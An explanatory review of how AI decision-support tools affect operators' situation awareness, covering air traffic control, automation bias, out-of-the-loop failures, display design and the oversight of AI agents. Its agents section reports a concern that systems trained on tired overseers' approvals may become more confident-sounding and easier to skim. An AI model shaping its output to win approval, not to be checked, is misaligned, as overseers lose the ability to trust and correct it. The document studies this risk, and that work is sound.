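# AI Decision Support and Operator Situation Awareness: Designing Forecasts and Recommendations That People Can Judge

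## Operators, decision-support tools and situation awareness

Decision-support tools are computer systems that help a person work out what is happening and choose what to do, but leave the choice to the person. Air traffic controllers, plant operators, clinicians, intelligence analysts and military staff all use them. Many newer tools rely on artificial intelligence, and they forecast events and recommend actions as well as displaying data. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, use the term "situation awareness" for a person's own understanding of what is going on around them. A good tool can improve that understanding, but it can also make the person feel that they no longer need it.

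An air traffic controller at a radar display is responsible for one sector of high-altitude airspace. Two airliners are flying level at 35,000 feet on converging courses. The software marks the pair in red, and text beside them warns that in eight minutes they will pass three nautical miles apart, closer than the five the rules require. Below the warning is a suggestion to turn the westbound aircraft ten degrees right. The controller has perhaps a minute to accept the turn, change it or ignore it, while also handling a dozen other flights and a pilot's request for a new altitude.

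The scene is invented, but similar software is being developed. In AVweb's *FAA Turns to AI To Ease ATC Strain*, US Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy describes a planned tool for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that would notify a controller when a slight change to one flight path would remove a conflict. The manufacturer Thales is studying a neural network that works alongside a certified conflict detector and proposes new trajectories. According to Aviation Week, the controller would still decide whether to use each proposal, and the system might enter service around 2030.

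The controller in the scene is the operator, the person who watches a situation, decides, and acts or orders action, using an AI tool as one source of information. Anything the tool shows is an output. Some outputs are processed data, such as a smoothed radar track, and some are assessments, such as "these two are converging." The red marking is an alert. The line about eight minutes and three miles is a forecast, a statement of what is likely to happen, given here without a probability. The suggested turn is a recommendation, a statement of what the operator should do. To produce it, the software combined the forecast with a weighting of goals and drawbacks. Its design or training led it to rank a turn above a climb, and a delay for the westbound flight above a delay for the other one.

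### The three levels

Air traffic controllers call their grasp of the traffic "the picture". The most influential account of it comes from the engineer Mica Endsley. In 1988 she defined situation awareness (SA) as perceiving "the elements in the environment within a volume of time and space", comprehending what they mean, and projecting their status into the near future. *Situation Awareness Information Requirements for En Route Air Traffic Control* (Endsley and Rodgers, 1994) applied the definition to controllers who handle aircraft cruising between airports.

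Level 1 is perception. The controller notices both aircraft and their call signs, altitudes, headings and speeds, along with the weather and the pilot's pending request. Level 2 is comprehension. The controller relates these facts to one another and to the goals of the job, and understands that the aircraft are at the same altitude on converging courses, with the gap between them shrinking toward the legal minimum. A novice may see everything an expert sees and still fail to put it together. Level 3 is projection. The controller works out that the aircraft will come too close in about eight minutes, which airspace will be free for a turn, and where the next conflict may develop.

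To find out what the picture has to contain, Endsley and Rodgers interviewed eight experienced controllers working as FAA instructors, using replays of real incidents to prompt their memories. The researchers broke the job down into goals, the decisions each goal involves, and the information each decision requires. Their level 3 list includes the effect of a proposed route change on separation, on the number of other potential conflicts, on fuel, and on workload in the controller's own and neighboring sectors. A controller needs these items to judge the suggested ten-degree turn, and the instruction alone includes none of them. The level 2 list includes the accuracy of the data, meaning how far to trust a displayed position, altitude or speed. The panel was small, and the instructors described what they would ideally like to know, whether or not the displays of 1994 could provide it.

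The levels matter in practice because people fail at them separately. Endsley and Rodgers cite a 1993 investigation of operational errors, cases in which aircraft came closer together than the rules allow, that traced 57% of the errors to problems with the radar display. Misidentified information, a level 1 failure, contributed to 14% of the errors. Inappropriate use of displayed data, which Endsley and Rodgers assign to levels 2 and 3, contributed to 47%, and some errors fell into both categories. Investigators have some freedom in how they classify errors after the fact, but the difference between 14% and 47% is large. In most of the display-related errors, the information was on the screen and the controller did not draw the right conclusion from it.

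Situation awareness is also distinct from decision-making. A well-trained controller who misunderstands the situation can choose badly, and a beginner can see exactly what is coming without knowing the right instruction to give. *A Situation Awareness Perspective on Human-AI Interaction* (2022) restates Endsley's further distinction between awareness, which is a state of knowledge, and situation assessment, which is the process of reaching that state. Software can do much of the assessment, but the operator does not necessarily gain the resulting knowledge.

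*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026), a review of fourteen earlier reviews, collects objections to the three-level model. One critic calls SA "just a label for a variety of cognitive processing activities". Others argue that perceiving, comprehending and projecting are too intertwined to separate into levels, since people's expectations guide where they look. The most developed rival is distributed situation awareness, which Neville Stanton and colleagues proposed in 2006. In their model, awareness belongs to the whole system of people and devices, and it matters little who or what holds a piece of information as long as it reaches the right place in time. This describes a cockpit reasonably well, since no pilot could remember everything the instruments track, but it is less useful for judging whether a person can catch a tool's mistake. To spot a bad turn,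 a controller can use only what he or she knows or can quickly find on the display, and a wrong figure inside the software is no help. Endsley's definition, which takes the individual operator as its unit, is therefore better for judging whether people can catch such mistakes.

### Awareness of the tool and of colleagues

A controller can understand the traffic without understanding the software. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a committee report on military uses of AI, treats awareness of the AI system as a requirement for overseeing it. This includes knowing the system's status, its current and likely future performance, and what information it has. Suppose the controller cleared the westbound flight onto a new route by radio a minute ago and nobody has entered the change. The software is still calculating from the old route. The controller may understand the traffic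 perfectly and still be unable to explain the red marking, or may trust it because nothing shows that its input is out of date. The committee expects such mismatches to be common, because people and AI systems take in information through different channels and interpret it differently.

Operators also need to keep track of their colleagues, and the National Academies committee uses two terms for this. Team situation awareness (SA) is the degree to which each member has the awareness that his or her own job requires, so a team falls short if the person who needs a fact doesn't know it, even if a colleague does. Shared SA covers only the facts that several members need and should understand in the same way. Endsley and Rodgers recount a near collision between two wide-body jets, a DC-10 and an L-1011, in which both kinds failed. The controller knew that the two aircraft might conflict but became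 absorbed in secondary tasks, stopped monitoring them and did not mention the problem to the relief controller. One of the pilots avoided a collision with a last-minute maneuver that injured 24 people.

In *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance in En Route Air*, Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999) planted lapses of this sort in simulated traffic. Twelve controllers, all instructors with long experience, handled the traffic with an assistant who was working with the experimenters. The assistant entered a wrong route into the computer and removed an aircraft's data label from the screen too early, while the simulated pilots read instructions back incorrectly or did not follow them. The controllers caught 54% of the planted errors on average, and 50% when they worked alone in a different scenario. Experts who were actively controlling the traffic therefore missed about half of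 the errors, with no AI tool involved.

### How researchers measure awareness

Since awareness is a state of knowledge, the direct way to measure it is to ask questions that have right answers. Two procedures dominate.

In Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter freezes the simulation at a moment the operator cannot predict, blanks or removes the displays, and asks about the situation at that moment. The score is the share of correct answers. Durso and colleagues tested knowledge of the present with questions such as "Which has the lower altitude, TWA799 or AAL957?" and tested projection by asking whether two named flights would be traffic for each other.

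The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), developed by Durso and colleagues, leaves the simulation running and the screens on. In the 1999 experiment, the controller's telephone line rang, the controller picked up when ready, and the experimenter read out a question and started a timer. Controllers took almost ten seconds to pick up and about four more to answer. SPAM mainly measures how quickly they answer, on the reasoning that good awareness often means knowing where to look. A controller does not need to memorize a call sign that is printed on the screen, and controllers do surprisingly badly when SAGAT questions ask for such details from memory.

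Moens and colleagues report how often each method detects a difference in awareness that researchers had reason to expect, such as one between two display designs. SAGAT did so in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 studies that administered it as intended. SPAM did so in 64%. These figures depend on the researchers' expectations being correct. If two displays actually produced equal awareness, a correct null result would count against the method. SPAM scores also partly reflect workload, and operators who can put off a question until a quiet moment will look better informed than they were. Reviewers disagree about whether freezing the task, as SAGAT does, disturbs it. In the counts that Moens and colleagues cite, SPAM harmed performance or raised workload in six of fifteen studies, and SAGAT did so in none of eleven.

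An easier method is to ask operators how aware they were. In the most common questionnaire, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), they rate such things as their understanding of the situation and the demands on their attention. But people who have lost awareness of the situation often do not know it. Willems and Truitt (1999), in *Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control*, had controllers handle simulated traffic as usual in some sessions and only monitor it in others. Their SPAM response times indicated lower awareness when they only monitored, but their own ratings did not change, so the ratings alone would have missed the decline.

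Other findings fit. Moens and colleagues found that most studies comparing SART with SAGAT or SPAM show no significant correlation, and that self-ratings tend to follow confidence and workload. They also shift with the outcome, so an operator whose session went well by luck is likely to report good awareness. In the experiment by Durso and colleagues, controllers who claimed more understanding left more control actions undone at the end of the session. The researchers suspect that the controllers took "understanding" to mean understanding of the present moment, at the expense of what was coming next, and with twelve participants the result is no more than a hint. Self-ratings do still record how sure the operator feels, which probably affects whether he or she bothers to check an output. They are weak evidence of what the operator knows. (Whether a high score on any of these measures goes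 with better work is a separate empirical matter.)

### Automation bias and appropriate reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a tool's output over contrary evidence, or to miss what the tool did not flag. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, sort the resulting mistakes into errors of commission and omission. The controller would commit an error of commission by ordering the ten-degree turn even though the radar plainly shows a third aircraft in the way. Overlooking a different converging pair because the software, working from an outdated flight plan, did not mark it in red would be an error of omission.

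Kahn and colleagues cite the British Post Office scandal as a real case of people trusting a system's output over other evidence. A faulty accounting system, which involved no AI, showed shortfalls at local branches, and 736 branch managers were wrongfully prosecuted. Those who relied on the system found it easier to believe in hundreds of thieves than in a software fault. Kahn and colleagues also cite the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, as an example of omission, where people fail to act because the system doesn't alert them. The system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver did not step in. The example is imperfect because he had also ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel, though none warned him about the trailer.

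The opposite mistake is to reject good advice, and Kahn and colleagues discuss a military case in which bias against the automation caused the harm. The goal is therefore appropriate reliance, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. An operator's acceptance rate is a poor measure of this. Suppose the conflict tool recommends 100 turns, of which 90 are sound. A controller who accepts all of them lets ten bad turns through. One who rejects ten at random will, on average, reject nine good turns and one bad one. An ideal controller rejects only the ten bad turns. The last two controllers have the same acceptance rate, but only the ideal one can tell sound recommendations from unsound ones. Acceptance rates also miss errors of omission, because when the tool shows nothing, there is nothing to accept or reject. Only an operator who is watching the traffic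 independently of the tool will catch those errors.

Any tool of this kind raises two questions. Can the operator judge the output, that is, tell what it is based on and whether it fits the case at hand? And does the operator still understand the situation well enough to manage when the tool is wrong or absent? A tool can do well on one and badly on the other. Our controller might know every aircraft in the sector but have no way to find out which route the software used for its forecast. Or the display might explain each turn so clearly that the controller can check every one, but has stopped monitoring the rest of the sector.

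## What it means to augment or replace situation awareness

A tool augments an operator's situation awareness if the operator understands the situation better with the tool than without it, and still understands it adequately when the tool is wrong or absent. It replaces that awareness if the operator acts on the tool's picture of the situation without having their own. While the tool works, an observer can't easily tell which is happening, because the controller with the two converging airliners will order the same ten-degree turn in either case.

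An examiner can tell whether a tool augments or replaces an operator's situation awareness by removing the tool or letting it fail, then testing what the operator knows. Suppose the examiner asks an air traffic controller twenty questions about the traffic, such as which flights share an altitude, which pair will converge next, and what a turn would do to the neighboring sector. The controller would answer 14 correctly when working without the software and 17 with it running. If the software fails and the controller can still answer 15, the software has augmented the controller's awareness. If the score drops to 6, the controller was relying on the software's picture of the traffic. A drop to 12 is a milder loss, and whether it matters depends on what the job demands in the minutes after a failure.

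A wrong tool tests an operator's situation awareness more than an absent one, because a wrong forecast looks just like a right one. To notice the error, the operator has to know something that contradicts the forecast. A controller who copes well with a blank screen might still accept a bad turn because the forecast behind it looked normal.

### Saving effort and delegating a task

Many tools take over work from operators without replacing their situation awareness. For example, software that calculates how close two aircraft will pass saves the controller some mental geometry. The controller still knows where both aircraft are and where they are going, and would notice if the software predicted that two aircraft on diverging courses would pass two miles apart.

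An operator can also hand over a whole subtask. In the experiment reported in *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), pilots did tracking and monitoring tasks by hand while also dealing with targets, and the computer helped only with the targets. In one condition, it located and identified each target and left the pilot to release the weapon. In another, it also released the weapon.

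Operators can delegate a subtask in this way and keep good awareness if the subtask has clear limits. They must know what the machine is handling, be able to see when it stops, and not need the details for the rest of the job. A controller could leave fuel calculations to software on these terms. Conflict detection is a poor candidate because controllers need the same knowledge to find conflicts as they do to grant a climb, sequence arrivals or answer a pilot.

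### How operators fall out of the loop

Operators who have to take over from a failed automatic system often do it slowly or badly. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) separates two meanings of "loop." In a control loop, a person's instruction changes what the machine does, while in an information loop, the person keeps receiving news of the situation. Someone who has to click "accept" before anything happens is in the control loop but may know almost nothing about what they are accepting.

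The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the trap in 1983, in *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper on industrial process control. Designers automate a plant because they consider human operators unreliable. They then leave the operators whatever they could not automate, which usually means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. People are bad at the watching, since even a motivated person cannot keep effective attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Taking over is difficult because a picture of the process takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator whom an alarm summons has no such warm-up. (Skills also fade with disuse, but that happens over months or years.)

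Operators can lose situation awareness when they monitor less. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, cite the Northwest Airlines jet that crashed on takeoff from Detroit in 1987, killing all but one of the people on board. The crew had not set the flaps and slats, the movable wing surfaces that provide extra lift at low speed, and the automatic system that should have warned them failed. Kaber and Endsley interpret the accident as a case in which the crew relied on that warning and did not check the settings themselves.

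Automation can also remove the signs that alert people to trouble. Bainbridge pointed out that a controller that corrects for a developing fault also hides it, so the operator sees normal readings until the machine can no longer compensate. Feedback failed more simply on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* in June 1995. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came loose soon after departure from Bermuda. The receiver switched to estimating the position from speed and heading, without correcting for wind or current. It signalled the change with a brief alarm and a few small letters on its display, and the autopilot kept steering by the estimated position. About 34 hours later the ship ran aground near Nantucket, some 17 miles from where the officers believed it was. *On Your Watch*, a study of automation on ships' bridges, treats the accident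 as part of a wider pattern in which a small trigger starts a series of misunderstandings between people and machines that deepens over time.

A third cause is harder to notice because it can affect even an operator who is paying attention and has all the data. People need to relate facts to one another much less when they judge someone else's plan than when they work out their own. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested this effect with a navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend a choice. They compared five levels of control, in which participants decided alone, the program advised them, it acted once they agreed, it acted unless they objected, or it decided and acted without them. Then the expert system failed and participants had to make the decisions themselves.

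Participants who had worked under full automation took longer to decide after the automation failed than those who had worked by hand. The delay was smaller at intermediate levels of automation. Awareness under full automation also dropped, but only at level 2, comprehension. Participants could still report the basic facts of the situation (level 1) about as well as the others, but they had a weaker grasp of what those facts meant for the task. Inattention is therefore an unlikely explanation, and Endsley and Kiris concluded that the shift from active to passive processing was most likely responsible. This was a low-stakes laboratory task, but the result suggests that putting all the data on the screen may not be enough to keep operators informed, because these participants had taken in the data and still understood the situation less well.

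### The case against replacement

The argument against tools that replace situation awareness has three premises: the operator is there to catch the tool's errors, catching them requires an understanding of the situation that does not come from the tool, and using the tool weakens that understanding. If all three hold, the tool undermines the safeguard that the operator was supposed to provide.

According to *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a report for NASA, organizations introduced decision aids with the explicit goal of reducing human error. Historically, then, the claim about the operator's purpose is nearly backwards, because the machine was there to catch the person's mistakes. A person who overrules a better machine can do great harm. In July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo jet were on a collision course above Überlingen in southern Germany. The Tupolev's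 collision-avoidance system instructed its crew to climb, and the Boeing's instructed its crew to descend. An air traffic controller who did not know about either instruction told the Tupolev to descend. Its crew followed the controller, the aircraft collided, and all 71 people on both planes died. International rules now require pilots to follow the collision-avoidance system even if a controller contradicts it.

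Whether an operator's veto reduces errors depends on how often the tool is wrong and how well the operator can tell its wrong recommendations from its right ones. Suppose the tool is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and the operator rejects a share *h* of its wrong recommendations and a share *f* of its right ones. If each rejected wrong recommendation prevents one error, each rejected right one causes one, and all errors are equally serious, the veto reduces errors only when *e* × *h* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*. For example, if ten turns in a hundred are bad and the controller spots half of the bad ones, the veto adds errors overall once the controller rejects more than five of the ninety good turns. If only one turn in a hundred is bad and the controller still spots half of the bad ones, the limit is about one good turn in two hundred. The operator therefore has to be more discriminating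 when the tool is more accurate.

This fits a result by Vaccaro and colleagues that Wilson and colleagues discuss. Across more than a hundred studies, combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The combinations lost performance compared with the AI when the AI outperformed the people, and gained when it did not. The better of the two is a demanding benchmark, because a person with an AI tool can do worse than the AI alone and still do better than they would unaided.

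Some errors do more harm than others. If accepting a bad turn leads to a collision and rejecting a good one leads to a two-minute delay, the controller can reasonably reject many good turns for each bad one caught. Average performance is also a poor guide to unusual cases. A controller who heard a pilot report smoke in the cockpit, for example, may have information the software lacks. The claim that operators are there to catch errors is therefore true only of some jobs. Where it is false, it would be more honest to stop presenting the operator as a safeguard. Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing" to mean advertising a human in the loop to make a system look good, and they are most suspicious where the person has no evident effect on the decisions.

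Even where the operator does have to catch errors, it may be enough to know when the tool is failing. A controller who learns that the conflict software has lost its radar feed can stop using it without knowing anything about the aircraft. The National Academies committee describes a form of oversight called "on-the-loop", in which people are not expected to step in before an error happens but may be able to switch the automation off or change its behavior afterward. That is reasonable for a tool that can stop safely, such as software that suggests fuel-saving routes, where an hour's outage wastes some fuel. Air traffic control cannot pause, and a controller who knows only that the software has failed still does not know where the aircraft are heading. The signal of failure also often comes from the equipment that is failing, and on the Detroit flight the warning system gave no sign that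 it was not working.

A deeper objection comes from Stanton's theory of distributed situation awareness, which places awareness in the whole system of people and devices. The parts of the system can hold different pictures as long as they are compatible, and one part can make up for a gap in another. On this view, it is not a defect for the controller to lack a picture of the traffic if a colleague or device can supply it in time.

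The *Royal Majesty* is a good test case because the correct position was on board throughout. The ship had a second, working receiver for Loran-C, a radio navigation system that used transmitters on land, but the officers treated it as a backup and did not compare its position with that of the GPS. Stanton's theory describes the failure accurately, since the information existed in the system but did not reach the people steering the ship. It also suggests a remedy that does not depend on the officers' awareness, a device that sounds an alarm when the two receivers disagree, and this counts against the premise. But the alarm would only have shown the officers that one of the positions was wrong. To decide which, they would have had to look at the water, the depth and the buoys, and understand what they saw. The National Academies' definition of team awareness includes this requirement, because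 it says the person who needs a fact must have it. So the premise holds in a weaker form, in which something independent of the tool has to expose the error and the operator has to understand enough to act on it.

Whether tools erode the operator's own picture of the situation is an empirical question, and there is evidence that they sometimes improve it. A tool that takes over one task frees attention for the others. Endsley and Rodgers (1997), in *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload*, showed twenty working controllers re-creations of real operational errors and stopped each replay twice to ask about the traffic. The controllers could report less when there were more aircraft and when they felt busier. Under heavy load, they seemed to give up on some aircraft and some details to keep track of the important ones. Endsley and Rodgers also summarize a study of 33 incidents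 that air traffic controllers had reported voluntarily. The most common failure of perception was not looking at available information. Distraction by another task accounted for 53% of those cases, high workload for 17.6%, and poor vigilance, the usual complaint about automation, for 11.8%. The sample is small and self-selected, but some of these controllers might have seen more if a tool had taken over one of their tasks.

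The pilots who got help with their targets bear this out. They made fewer tracking errors than those who did everything by hand, even though nobody helped them with the tracking. When the computer also took over the weapon release, however, pilots responded more slowly in the monitoring task than when they kept that decision themselves. Giving up the last step left them with less to do and did not make them more alert. (These are measures of performance, so they are only indirect evidence about awareness.)

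When a tool frees an operator's attention, that attention does not automatically go to the situation. Endsley and Rodgers cite several studies that found more operational errors under low and moderate workload than under high workload. Controllers may become less attentive when little is happening, or quiet periods may just be more common than busy ones; the data were not enough to tell which. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes earlier evidence as mixed on how the loss of awareness varies with the degree of automation. The premise of the case against replacement is therefore true of particular tools in particular jobs, and designers need to test each one. The case is sound against a tool that fails such a test in a job where the operator really is the safeguard, but not against decision support in general.

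### Stanislav Petrov and the five missiles

On the night of September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The computer showed that the United States had launched a missile, then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors, and he reported that the warning was a false alarm. No missiles arrived, and investigators later concluded that the satellite had registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as the flare of rocket engines.

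Petrov could not see the American missile fields, so almost all his level 1 awareness came from the equipment. But he had other knowledge to draw on, according to the accounts he gave the *Washington Post* in 1999 and the BBC in 2013. He expected a real attack to involve many missiles, because a country that opened a nuclear war with only five would invite destruction in return. He knew that the satellite system was new and thought it had gone into service too early. He also found it suspicious that the alarm had passed about thirty levels of checks so easily. Other operators told him that they had registered no missiles, although under the rules only the computer's readout counted.

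Of these, only the expectation about how a war would begin was wholly independent of the warning system. The lack of confirmation from others was partly independent, but it was weak evidence because ground radars could not detect a missile until it rose above the horizon. The doubts about the satellites came from knowledge of the warning system itself. Together, these gave no independent picture of what was happening in the United States, but they were enough to make the warning look implausible. An operator with a good general understanding of the domain and the tool can evidently catch an error even without current data of his own.

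Petrov's case supports only limited conclusions. He told the BBC that he had put the odds at about fifty-fifty. His main argument relied on an assumption about American strategy, which an enemy who knew of it could have exploited with a small first strike. People remember him because he turned out to be right. He also believed that his colleagues, career soldiers without his civilian education, would have passed the warning on, in which case the safeguard depended on who was on duty that night.

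### Is situation awareness a folk model?

All of this assumes that situation awareness is a real thing that an operator can have or lose. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel disputed that in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004). They use "folk model" to mean a popular idea that sounds scientific but explains little. Such models replace one label with another instead of breaking the phenomenon down into measurable parts. They are hard to falsify, and people apply them far outside the setting in which they arose. For example, an investigator might write that the *Royal Majesty* ran aground because its officers had lost situation awareness. That explanation is circular, because the investigator's evidence for the loss is the grounding itself.

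In 2008, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens defended the concept of situation awareness, along with mental workload and trust in automation. They argued mainly that an operator's awareness can be checked against the facts. For example, researchers can compare an operator's belief that two aircraft are at the same altitude with their actual altitudes. Awareness is also distinct from performance, so researchers can measure it separately from the outcome, which leaves the concept open to refutation.

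Dekker and Hollnagel's complaint applies fully to labels assigned after an accident, but much less to the experiment by Endsley and Kiris. Endsley and Rodgers cite a 1995 analysis by Endsley, which reported that 88% of major airline accidents involving pilot error also involved a problem with situation awareness. The analysts assigned that label to crews they already knew had crashed. In the experiment, the questions had right answers and the scores were not fixed in advance; the results for perception and comprehension differed. The distinction between augmenting and replacing situation awareness depends only on evidence like the experiment's. A skeptic can drop the word "awareness" and still ask how many of the twenty questions the controller can answer once the software has failed.

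### AI agents and their overseers

AI agents are programs, usually built on large language models, that carry out many steps of a task on their own. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires. An agent produces plans, commands and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them, and periodically stops to ask for permission. Users come to approve one request after another without looking closely, which is known as approval fatigue. In research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and lost familiarity with the code they had to review.

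That is replacement in the strict sense, because the programmers approved the work based on the agent's own account of it. It also goes further than what Endsley and Kiris observed. Their participants still knew the basic facts but no longer understood what those facts meant, whereas a programmer who reads the plan and skips the code may not know the facts either.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a risk that Bainbridge's plant operators did not face. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on users' reactions, including approvals. A tired overseer approves whatever reads smoothly. If those approvals count as success in training, later versions of the system may sound more confident and be easier to skim, which makes scrutiny even less likely. They do not claim to have measured this feedback loop.

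They also answer several objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize as they happen, and that agents are changing too fast for habits to settle. The contrast between the tasks is convincing, but the evidence for lasting harm is thinner, and much of it is programmers' self-reports. They also cite a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this is weak evidence about whether a supervisor would notice an agent deleting the wrong file.

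Others object that vigilant oversight will become less necessary as AI systems become better aligned with what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated such reliability and that laws such as the EU's AI Act require effective oversight now. Mistaken vetoes complicate both positions, because as errors become rarer, an overseer who even occasionally rejects sound actions will do more harm than good unless the remaining errors are severe. Some errors are severe when agents can delete data or move money.

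Giving a human an approval button is not enough to show that oversight exists. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) treats oversight as a matter of degree and says the operator needs a usable idea of the system's current state, likely next actions and performance limits. The operator also needs awareness of the situation, the authority to intervene and enough time to do so before harm occurs. An officer who is allowed to halt an agent, but has only twenty seconds to do it and no idea what the agent will do next, has the authority to intervene but lacks the time and understanding that oversight requires.

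## Data, forecasts and recommendations: what each leaves to the operator

How much an operator has to work out alone depends on how much of the analysis the tool does. If software only highlights two aircraft, the controller still has to judge whether they will conflict and what to do about it. Software that recommends a turn has already answered both questions, rightly or wrongly, before the controller looks at the screen.

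### The four stages of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives designers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. The framework divides the work a machine can take over into four stages. In information acquisition, the machine gathers, filters or highlights data. In information analysis, it combines the data into an estimate of what is happening or will happen. In decision selection, it picks an action or narrows the choice. In action implementation, it carries out the action. In a hospital, for example, a device might highlight a patient's abnormal symptoms, one program might combine them into a diagnosis, another might recommend a drug, and a pump might deliver it.

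Each stage can be partly or fully automated. At the decision stage, software may list several options, propose one, act unless a person objects, or act without asking. The stages can also be automated largely independently of one another. A physician can choose the treatment after a fully automatic diagnosis, or make the diagnosis and let software choose the treatment.

Researchers combine stage and level into a "degree of automation", which rises when a tool reaches a later stage or does more within a stage. The degree is only a ranking, and it can't be used to compare a tool that analyzes thoroughly but gives no advice with one that analyzes crudely and lists a few options.

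The stages describe the machine's work, while the three levels of situation awareness (SA) describe what a person knows. The table below shows the stage and SA level for each output from the air traffic example.

| Output | Stage | SA it supplies | What it leaves to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted data: two aircraft shown brighter than the rest | Acquisition | Level 1, for those aircraft | What the data mean, and everything the software did not highlight |
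| Alert: the red marking | Acquisition or analysis | Level 1, as a prompt to look | Why the alert appeared and how serious it is |
| Assessment: "these two are converging" | Analysis | Level 2, for one relationship | Whether the data are right, and what will happen next |
| Forecast: three miles apart in eight minutes | Analysis | Level 3, for one event | Whether the forecast's assumptions hold, what else will happen, and what to do |
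| Recommendation: turn ten degrees right | Decision selection | None by itself | The whole picture needed to judge the turn |

Alerts are hard to classify as data, forecasts or recommendations because very different processes can produce the same warning. A bedside monitor that sounds when a pulse crosses a fixed limit does almost no analysis. Air traffic conflict software has to project two flight paths before it can flag them, so its alert contains a forecast that the controller can't see.

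A recommendation comes from a later stage than a forecast and takes more processing to produce, but it gives the operator less information about the situation. For example, the instruction "turn ten degrees right" leaves out the other aircraft and how the software weighed delay against fuel. To check it, the controller has to work out what situation would justify the turn, then see whether the display shows that situation. With a forecast or an assessment, the controller can reason from the state of the traffic to an action.

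An operator can be given one level of awareness and still lack the levels beneath it. For example, a controller can read that two flights will pass three miles apart without knowing their routes. Most real tools show several outputs together, which helps if the operator looks at more than the last one.

### Status displays and command displays

If recommendations give operators less information for checking them than descriptions do, wrong recommendations should do more harm than wrong descriptions. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested this with 27 pilots who flew 20 simulated landing approaches in icing conditions. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that described the icing, and nine had a command display that gave instructions for responding to it. The researchers varied whether the aid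 was accurate, whether the pilots were familiar with that type of icing, when the ice appeared and whether the autopilot was on.

Either display improved the pilots' handling of the ice when its information was accurate, but made them do worse than pilots with no aid when it was inaccurate. The loss was particularly large with the command display and in types of icing the pilots did not know. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

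The groups were small, and the advantage of status displays was only relative, since a wrong description of the ice also left pilots worse off than no description. Whether that advantage justifies leaving out the command depends on how often the aid is wrong. As an invented example, suppose a correct command raised the share of well-handled approaches by two percentage points over a correct status display, and a wrong command lowered it by 20 points compared with a wrong status display. Commands would then be better overall if the aid was wrong in fewer than about one case in eleven. A designer would need real figures to choose between the two displays.

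Crocoll and Coury found a similar asymmetry in 1990, in a task where people identified aircraft and decided whether to engage them. Status information and recommendations worked about equally well when correct, but incorrect recommendations hurt performance more than incorrect status information did.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) made the comparison in a simulated command-and-control task, in which participants matched enemy targets with friendly units that could fire on them. An automated aid either organized the relevant information or gave recommendations in one of three forms, and it was right 80% of the time in some sessions and 60% in others. At 80%, the aid's errors reduced participants' accuracy more when it gave recommendations than when it organized information. At 60%, errors in the organized information also reduced accuracy. People may stop checking recommendations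 that are usually right, and so fail to notice the wrong ones.

Analysis without advice can still mislead people. A conflict detector gives no instructions, yet Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, found that controllers' performance fell significantly when the detector was imperfect. With a reliable detector, controllers found conflicts sooner and more accurately than without automation. Missed conflicts tended to harm performance more than false alarms did, but the trend was marginal. If it is real, it is probably because a false alarm gives the controller two aircraft to check, whereas a missed conflict leaves the display looking normal.

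### Separating the information from the advice

Unlike a status display, a command display tells people what to do and doesn't describe the situation. If people do badly with it, either difference could be responsible. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) varied the two separately in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* to test several researchers' argument that people given an answer see little point in studying the information behind it. If that argument is right, extra information should help most when no recommendation comes with it.

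The 142 participants, all students, chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 120 simulated missions. The map showed how long each vehicle would take, how easily outsiders could discover it and how much fuel it would burn, with lower numbers being better. Each mission weighted these differently. If time and discoverability counted for 45% each and fuel for 10%, a fast, inconspicuous vehicle would be the better choice even if it used a lot of fuel. The map also showed four environmental factors, such as traffic, which changed a vehicle's numbers only if they lay on its path. Participants had a minute to choose.

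One group saw only this basic display. A second group also saw bar graphs of the software's score for each vehicle, adjusted for the factors on its path. A third group saw the same bars with the arithmetic above them, including a symbol for each factor and the amount the software added or subtracted. Everyone did 60 missions with a recommendation, shown as a larger picture of one vehicle outlined in yellow, and 60 without.

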